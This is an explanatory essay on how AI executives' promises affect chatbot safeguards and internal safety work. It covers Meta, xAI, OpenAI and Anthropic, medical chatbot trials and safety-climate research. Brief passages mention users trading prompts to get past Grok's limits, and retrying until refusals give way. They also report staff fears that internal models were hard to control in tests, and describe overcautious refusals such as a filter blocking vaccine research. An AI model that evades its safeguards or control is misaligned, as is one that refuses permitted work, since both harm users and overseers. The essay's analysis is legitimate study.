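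The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or less. The models are also several generations old. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on medical tests but didn't know whether users would benefit. Better medical knowledge could add little to naming conditions, because the old models were already right about 95% of the time when they had the facts. A newer model would have to ask better questions and make its main conclusion clearer. There was more room for improvement in recommending the next step, where the models alone were right only 56% of the time. The 2026 test of ChatGPT Health that Scott Winters's lawyers cite suggests that this weakness remained. But that test involved no patients, so it can't show whether the gap between the model's performance alone and users' performance with it has narrowed.

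### What refusals and reminders teach

When a model refuses a request, the user can give up, rephrase it or go elsewhere. The cases in sexual content and science include examples of rephrasing and going elsewhere. Some Grok users traded prompts for getting past its limits. Sebastian van de Meer, the security blogger whose session Anthropic's filters interrupted, applied for wider access the same day. People who give up are harder to find, because they have little reason to write about it.

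Inconsistent refusals reward people for trying again. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 60% of the time, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

Someone who gets an answer on the third try learns that the earlier refusals depended on luck or wording, and may then take a well-founded refusal no more seriously. If the company's chief executive has also said the product does this sort of thing, the user has even more reason to treat the refusal as a fault.

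IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half the cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor. These false alarms resemble wrongful refusals because they stopped people who were following the rule.

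Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated into louder warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned from the reminders to satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel in time, more than to pay attention. In the seconds around each reminder, they looked away from the road more and took both hands off the wheel more often.

Fourteen drivers are too few to show how common this is, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked someone out. Chatbot users can also open a competitor's product in seconds, so a strict refusal may send them to a more permissive chatbot. A driver who triggers a lockout still has to drive the car.

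But strict safeguards do not necessarily annoy people into resisting them. In the 2022 survey, the vast majority of owners who had received attention reminders found them helpful. After the researchers explained what lockouts were for, most owners also thought lockouts would make them feel safer. An AI company might get a similar response if its model explained why it was declining a request and what it could do instead.

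### When useful help goes unused

People can also rely on a product too little. In the medical trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers included one. So in at least half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's answer didn't include one. Distrust may not be the main reason, since the models usually suggested wrong conditions too.

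Professionals have the same difficulty. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 doctors. Access to a language model did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own.

Promises can put people off. Mezha's *Tesla Autopilot scares off customers more often than it attracts them* reports a 2025 American survey in which 14% of people said that Full Self-Driving made them more likely to buy a Tesla, and 35% said it made them less likely. Respondents may have been reacting to crashes or to Musk's politics as much as to his claims about the software.

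A general warning also has a cost if it works. Suppose that people alone answer a set of easy health questions correctly 60% of the time and that a chatbot gets 85% right. If everyone followed the chatbot, 85% of their answers would be right. Now suppose that a warning leads a fifth of them to ignore it:

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%

The warning has made people worse off. On a harder set of questions, where people alone are still right 60% of the time but the chatbot only 40%, the same warning helps:

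0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%

The same label above every answer can't suit both the easy and the harder questions. A warning that appears only with the harder questions would keep the benefit on the easy ones, but the company would have to know and admit which questions its model gets wrong.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have isolated the effect of an executive's statement. The naming surveys tested a word that already had a reputation. The AAA experiment changed the name, the emphasis and the presenter's manner together. The surveys of owners didn't separate the effect of advertising from the effects of design and years of experience, and the chatbot experiments tested warnings without a competing promise. Chief executives could plausibly persuade people more than a product page does, because they seem to know the product from the inside, or less, because people discount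 what a salesman says.

A suitable experiment would use an invented company, so that no participant already had an opinion of it. Every participant would use the same chatbot, under the same name, to answer health questions that doctors had already answered. The researchers would make the chatbot give wrong answers to some of them. Beforehand, a third of participants would read a post by the chief executive saying that the chatbot reads test results accurately. Another third would read the same sentence on a product page, and the rest would read nothing about accuracy. Half of each group would also see a warning.

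The researchers would mainly measure how often people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. They would also count how often people rejected correct answers and how often they opened a reliable source to check. Comparing the post with the product page would show whether it matters who makes the promise. Comparing the groups with and without the warning would show whether the promise weakens the warning's effect.

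The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that people accept a wrong answer 40% of the time after reading the product page and 46% after reading the post. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, with one wrong answer per person, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 0.54) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,064 people

Six groups would require nearly 6,400 participants in total, about two and a half times as many as in the flattery experiment. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number needed. The participants should also come back after a few weeks of using the chatbot, because the driving studies had conflicting results on whether experience corrects a first impression.

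xAI could learn something sooner from its own records. Musk urged people to send Grok their medical data on 3 January and again on 17 February 2026, and the company could compare the number of medical images that users uploaded in the days before and after each post. A sudden rise would suggest that people had followed the invitation. To find out whether they trusted the answers, someone would have to ask them whether they still saw a doctor.

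## What do mixed signals do to safety work inside a company?

The people who maintain the safeguards also hear an executive's promise. An xAI engineer who sees Musk tell the public to send Grok their X-rays may wonder whether to spend the next week training Grok to be more careful with X-rays. If enough engineers decide against it, the safeguard weakens without anyone ordering it.

Nobody seems to have measured this inside an AI company. The closest evidence comes from organisational psychologists, who have spent more than forty years studying how workers in factories, hospitals and elsewhere figure out what their managers really want.

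### What employees learn from their managers

The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of a safety climate in 1980. Griffin and Curcuruto quote a definition of it as the unified picture workers have of safety in their organisation. Later researchers paid more attention to competing goals. *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* describes a safety climate as employees' shared sense of how safety ranks against other aims, such as productivity.

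Most employers say that safety comes first, so employees learn little from hearing it. They learn more from what their employer does when safety conflicts with another goal. If a foreman insists on a weekly machine check except when an order is late, the crew will conclude that the order matters more, whatever he tells them about safety.

Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues, in *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, surveyed 54 nursing teams about whether their head nurses' actions on safety matched their words. Where they matched better, the teams gave safety a higher priority and nurses felt freer to speak up about mistakes. Teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer treatment errors, but teams that felt freer to speak up reported more, probably because they hid fewer. A rise in reported problems can therefore be a good sign.

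Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have linked safety climate to accidents. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, cite one by Sharon Clarke, which found a correlation of −0.33 in studies that measured the climate first and injuries afterwards. This is a moderate link. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve, the share of workplaces with a better-than-average climate that also had fewer injuries than average would be

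0.5 + arcsin(0.33) ÷ π ≈ 61%

compared with 39% of the other workplaces.

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, compared safety climate with influences such as workers' knowledge, motivation and personality. Knowledge and motivation had the strongest links to whether people worked safely, and climate came close behind. Accidents and injuries were most strongly linked to the climate shared by a whole group. Beus and colleagues found that employees' view of how committed management was to safety predicted injuries better than any other part of the climate. An executive's conduct probably affects that part most directly.

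Cause and effect are harder to separate. A bad climate may cause injuries, but workers also learn something about their employer from an injury. Beus and colleagues found that, for whole groups, past injuries predicted the climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Clarke had found the opposite, with a correlation of only −0.22 in studies that counted past injuries, but she had mixed studies of groups with studies of individuals. The injury counts are also unreliable. A US government audit suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline, so a company with fearful workers can look safer than it is.

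The best evidence that managers' behaviour matters comes from an experiment Zohar published in 2002. He gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers, and made sure the supervisors' own managers saw it too. The supervisors then talked about safety more often, and minor injuries fell.

### From factories to AI companies

These numbers don't transfer directly to OpenAI or Meta. A factory worker who skips a check may lose a finger, whereas an engineer who loosens a filter may harm a stranger months later and never hear about it. Factory injuries are fairly easy to define, but people still argue about whether a chatbot caused Scott Winters's embolism. There are also too few leading AI companies to calculate a meaningful correlation between climate and harm.

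Hospitals are a somewhat closer comparison, since patients as well as staff are at risk there. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a 2025 study, reports a path coefficient of 0.62 between safety climate and safety performance, a strong positive association in its statistical model. But according to the study, researchers haven't definitively established that climate is the cause.

AI researchers may also be less likely than factory workers to adapt to a bad climate. Many have strong views about safety and can find another well-paid job within weeks, so they may argue or leave instead. *The Impact of Transformational Leadership on Safety Climate and Individual Safety Behavior* mentions another of Clarke's meta-analyses, of 51 studies, in which climate affected behaviour partly through workers' commitment to the organisation and job satisfaction. If that holds in AI companies, mixed signals could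 do much of their damage by driving away the people who care most about safeguards.

The way people learn a company's priorities probably does carry over. Employees anywhere can notice which goal their company puts first when two conflict, and a chief executive's public promise is an unusually visible clue.

### How a promise changes the argument

A promise with a date gives everyone in the company a deadline, including the people whose tests might show that the product isn't ready. NASA had publicly committed to flying the space shuttle up to 24 times a year, and the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* disaster found that the schedule had put pressure on safety decisions.

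A promise can also shift the burden of proof. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission investigating the accident that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice.

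The burden of proof matters because safety tests are often inconclusive. At Halden, the invented company whose chief executive wants people to upload chest scans, the safety team thinks the chatbot should miss no more than 5% of tumours. The team tests it on 100 scans that show tumours, and it misses eight. Allowing for chance, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%, so the test doesn't prove that the chatbot meets the standard or that it fails.

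On the same evidence, Halden waits if the product team has to show that the chatbot is good enough, but launches if the safety team has to show that it isn't. With 400 scans and the same share of misses, the range would narrow to about 5.5% to 11%, which would prove the safety team's case. But the team needs time to collect another 300 scans, and it may not have any before the promised date.

A promise to relax a rule makes the rule look temporary. When Musk said that Tesla would probably soon let drivers text, an engineer working on the camera that detects phones had good reason to work on something else. Even if the rule stayed in place for another year, the company might put less effort into enforcing it.

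These pressures don't always win. Altman's December date for ChatGPT's adult mode, which staff and advisers opposed, slipped twice before OpenAI shelved the plan.

### Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's chatbots

Meta is a good test case because a state obtained some of its internal messages. In April 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends but wants about fifteen. He thought AI companions could help people who lacked company but doubted they would replace in-person friendship. A few days later, he told the technology newsletter Stratechery that everyone without a human therapist would have an AI.

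That August, Reuters revealed Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, although they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let chatbots give false medical information, because Meta didn't require accuracy. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

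In most of the other cases, the written rule was stricter than the executive's promise. Meta's rule was so lax that the company wouldn't defend it once it became public. The rule also didn't require accuracy, which made it a poor fit for the promised AI therapist.

Court filings give a partial view of how Meta set its limits. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. In January 2026, Reuters reported on emails and messages the state had obtained. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations, and that he approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

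Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages himself, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. An internal summary from February 2024 records his view that companions should be less restricted than the safety teams proposed, on the principle of "choice and non-censorship". But he also wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned that sexualised conversations could become one of the main ways teenagers used the chatbots.

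Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* describes another exchange, in which an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, calling it a "Mark decision". The employee was reporting what other managers said Zuckerberg had decided, so the message is weak evidence of his reasons. It is better evidence of what his staff believed, which is what matters in research on safety climate. Staff who hear that the boss has decided may stop collecting evidence against the decision.

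Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the state had relied on selected documents. He argued that even those showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The February summary supports him on that point but doesn't address the complaint about parental controls.

In March 2026, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had wilfully broken New Mexico's consumer protection laws and ordered it to pay $375 million, News From The States reports. Meta said it would appeal. The case covered harm to children on Facebook and Instagram in general, so the verdict doesn't establish what Zuckerberg decided about chatbots, or why.

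Meta's staff were arguing about companions and parental controls in early 2024, more than a year before Zuckerberg's interviews, so the interviews can't have caused the decisions on either. This timing is a problem for the theory that public promises weaken safety work. Zuckerberg also gave no date, so there was no public deadline. More likely, his private preferences shaped both the limits and what he later told interviewers.

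The burden of proof seems to have fallen on the objectors. Staff who wanted parental controls had to argue for them, and the product went ahead without them. Reuters' sources also said that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. A manager who heard that would probably hesitate to propose another restriction.

Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, about nineteen months after the exchanges about them, and suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026. Together, these measures went further than the employees who lost the argument in 2024 had asked for, but they came only after the leak, a public outcry and a lawsuit that was about to go to trial.

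### Departures at xAI and OpenAI

xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, or one for every 28 to 42 million of Grok's monthly users. Other employees may have worked on safety under different titles, but Axios reports that an index of AI companies' safety practices found no evidence that xAI or Meta invested more than minimally in safety research.

CNN reported in January 2026, during the Grok image affair, that Musk had told xAI staff at an earlier meeting that he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around the time of the meeting, three employees who had worked on safety, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. They gave no public reasons. If CNN's account is right, staff didn't have to infer Musk's view of the restrictions from his posts, because he had told them directly.

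A larger wave of departures followed in February (Axios *AI+*, 2026). A former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. But Musk was reorganising the company after its merger with SpaceX, and said this had meant parting with some people. Most of those who left had not worked on safety, and start-ups lose staff after mergers for many reasons. The size of the safety team before the departures is therefore better evidence of xAI's safety climate than the departures themselves.

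The best-known resignation over safety came earlier, in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same week that it launched GPT-4o. He and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led a team working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

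Leike's complaint closely matches the description of a poor safety climate. OpenAI had announced that his team's work was important, but he judged its real priority by what the team received. Employees can stop believing a company's safety promises in the same way that users stop heeding warnings. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. The move gave him a stake in how the two companies compared, although he may well have chosen Anthropic because he already believed what he had written.

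OpenAI disbanded his team. In February 2026 it also dismantled its mission alignment team, which was supposed to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). A company can move safety work into other teams without doing less of it, but employees who see a safety team disbanded have to take that on trust.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

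Employees at the leading companies are now worried about unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

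This case is unusual because the executives' public statements were cautious. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry, and Amodei had written an essay about pacing the frontier. The staff who spoke to Mills doubted that the companies would act on those statements. The research on nursing teams suggests that a mismatch between leaders' words and actions does harm whichever of the two is more cautious, so a careful speech won't reassure employees who expect the next launch to go ahead anyway.

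Both companies could point to actions as well as words. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". In August, OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model over possible cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman wrote then that the company had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outran its safety work. Employees should take the delay of a valuable product seriously as evidence that a company cares about safety, because faking concern that way would be expensive.

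Public criticism continued in September, when Jacob Coxon wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Fortune (2026) reports. Fortune also covered a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and quoted the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, the usual picture of worried juniors and reckless bosses is too simple, since a chief executive could share the staff's fears and still decide to go ahead. According to the same account, companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear that "less responsible" competitors would overtake them.

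### When the boss overrules the safety team

An overruled safety team isn't necessarily right. Its members answer for the harm a release causes, but seldom for the benefits lost to a delay. Left to themselves, they might produce a chatbot that refuses to explain a blood test or a biology filter that blocks vaccine research. Weighing those losses against the risks is a large part of a chief executive's job. Zuckerberg's preference for choice over censorship is a respectable position for adults. It is harder to defend for 14-year-olds, though reasonable people disagree about how much freedom teenagers should have.

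The evidence also comes from people with a reason to complain. Employees who resign are unhappier than those who stay, some join competitors, and New Mexico's lawyers chose the messages that helped their case. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news report but a small share of two companies with thousands of employees. For every decision that leaks, there may be dozens in which a leader listened to the safety team and nobody saw a reason to tell a journalist.

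There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who stay often own shares and have signed confidentiality agreements. Their silence doesn't show that they are content. In May 2024, the month Leike left, journalists found that departing employees could lose their vested shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticised the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms.

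It is better to judge a decision to overrule the safety team by how the leader made it. If the leader gives reasons, names the evidence that would change the decision and has the written rule amended, the team can still win later arguments. Meta's staff got none of these with "Mark decision", at least in the messages that have become public.

### Reviewing what the chief executive says

The most direct attempt to check an executive's posts before they appear involved Musk. In August 2018 he wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued him for misleading investors. In the settlement that September, he and Tesla each paid $20 million, he gave up the chairmanship, and Tesla agreed to require advance approval for any of his posts that could contain important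 information for shareholders.

The approval policy went badly from the start. In February 2019 Musk posted, without asking for approval, that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. He corrected himself a few hours later. The SEC asked a court to hold him in contempt and said he hadn't submitted a single post about Tesla for approval since the policy began. Musk argued the post had only repeated public information. He and the SEC settled again in April by listing the subjects that needed approval, such as production figures and finances.

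The Wall Street Journal later reported that the SEC had written to Tesla about two more posts that nobody had approved, including one in which Musk called the share price too high. Tesla said the posts didn't need approval. Musk then asked the courts to end the agreement, but they refused, and in April 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

Nobody can count the posts that Musk softened or never sent because of the agreement, so it may have done more good than this record suggests. Its two obvious weaknesses were that the reviewers worked for a company he ran and that the SEC could act only after a post had reached millions of people. The agreement also protected shareholders rather than drivers, and his answer about texting at the wheel doesn't clearly fall under any of the listed subjects.

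Drug companies have a more established system for checking claims. Before an American drug company uses an advertisement or brochure, lawyers, doctors and regulatory specialists typically compare each claim with the uses the FDA has approved. The company must also send the agency a copy when it first uses the material. The review works fairly well for written claims because the reviewers have one authoritative text to compare them with. An AI company would first have to decide whether to compare a post with its usage policy, its disclaimer or what the model does.

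Review works much less well on what people say aloud. Pfizer made compliance commitments to the US government in 2004, when it settled a case over a subsidiary's promotion of the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses. In 2009 it paid $2.3 billion over its promotion of the painkiller Bextra and other drugs. Prosecutors said some of that promotion took place while Pfizer was negotiating the earlier settlement. Salespeople could still talk to doctors in private, as Parke-Davis's had done in the 1950s. A chief executive's late-night replies to strangers on X are more like those conversations than like a brochure, which can be reviewed before it goes out.

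### Changing the rule first

A simpler fix is to change the safeguards before the chief executive announces the new use. Anthropic did roughly this in August 2026, when it retrained its biology classifier and then told users that far fewer harmless questions would trigger it. The safety team had finished its tests before anyone outside expected a result, so a disappointing test would not have embarrassed anyone. Meta did the reverse in August 2025, when it corrected its standards after a reporter asked about them.

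At Halden, the chief executive would tell the staff about the plan to invite users to upload scans, and the safety team would test the chatbot on 400 scans. If the results were good enough, the company would amend its terms and train the chatbot to explain its limits before posting the invitation. Otherwise, it would drop the plan, and users would never know about it.

This approach mostly restricts the executive, who can't think aloud in interviews or get ahead of a competitor's announcement. The company may also rewrite a good rule to fit a bad promise. Several departments can approve a terrible rule, as happened with Meta's standards, so the approach prevents contradictions more reliably than it prevents harm. But somebody has to put the change in writing and sign it, which at least gives people who disagree a chance to object.

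### Outside auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord with President Trump, promising to let outsiders check their safety work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and have independent board members oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed.

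The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

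The accord has no track record yet. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism "and police yourselves". Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. An auditor whom the company hires and instructs could easily end up like the Tesla lawyers who were supposed to approve Musk's posts.

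Still, the board committee could help with the problem that Meta's messages illustrate. If auditors report to directors who don't answer to the chief executive, a safety team that has lost an argument has somewhere else to take its evidence. The accord also gives the company a public deadline for safety work, so deadline pressure, which usually works against safeguards, supports them here.

But the accord covers only part of the problem. It mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not what executives tell the public. Its listed risks also don't include a chatbot that diagnoses patients or flirts with teenagers. An auditor could do everything the accord describes without checking whether Grok reads X-rays as well as Musk says.

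Fortune (2026) reports that in the second phase of its case against Meta, New Mexico asked the court to appoint a child safety monitor for at least five years, at Meta's expense, with the power to investigate the company's internal systems and publish regular reports. The monitor would take confidential reports from Meta's employees, so someone who thought an executive had wrongly overruled the safety team could tell an outsider without resigning first. Meta objected that the state's demands singled out one company among the hundreds of apps that teenagers use, and infringed on parents' rights and free expression.
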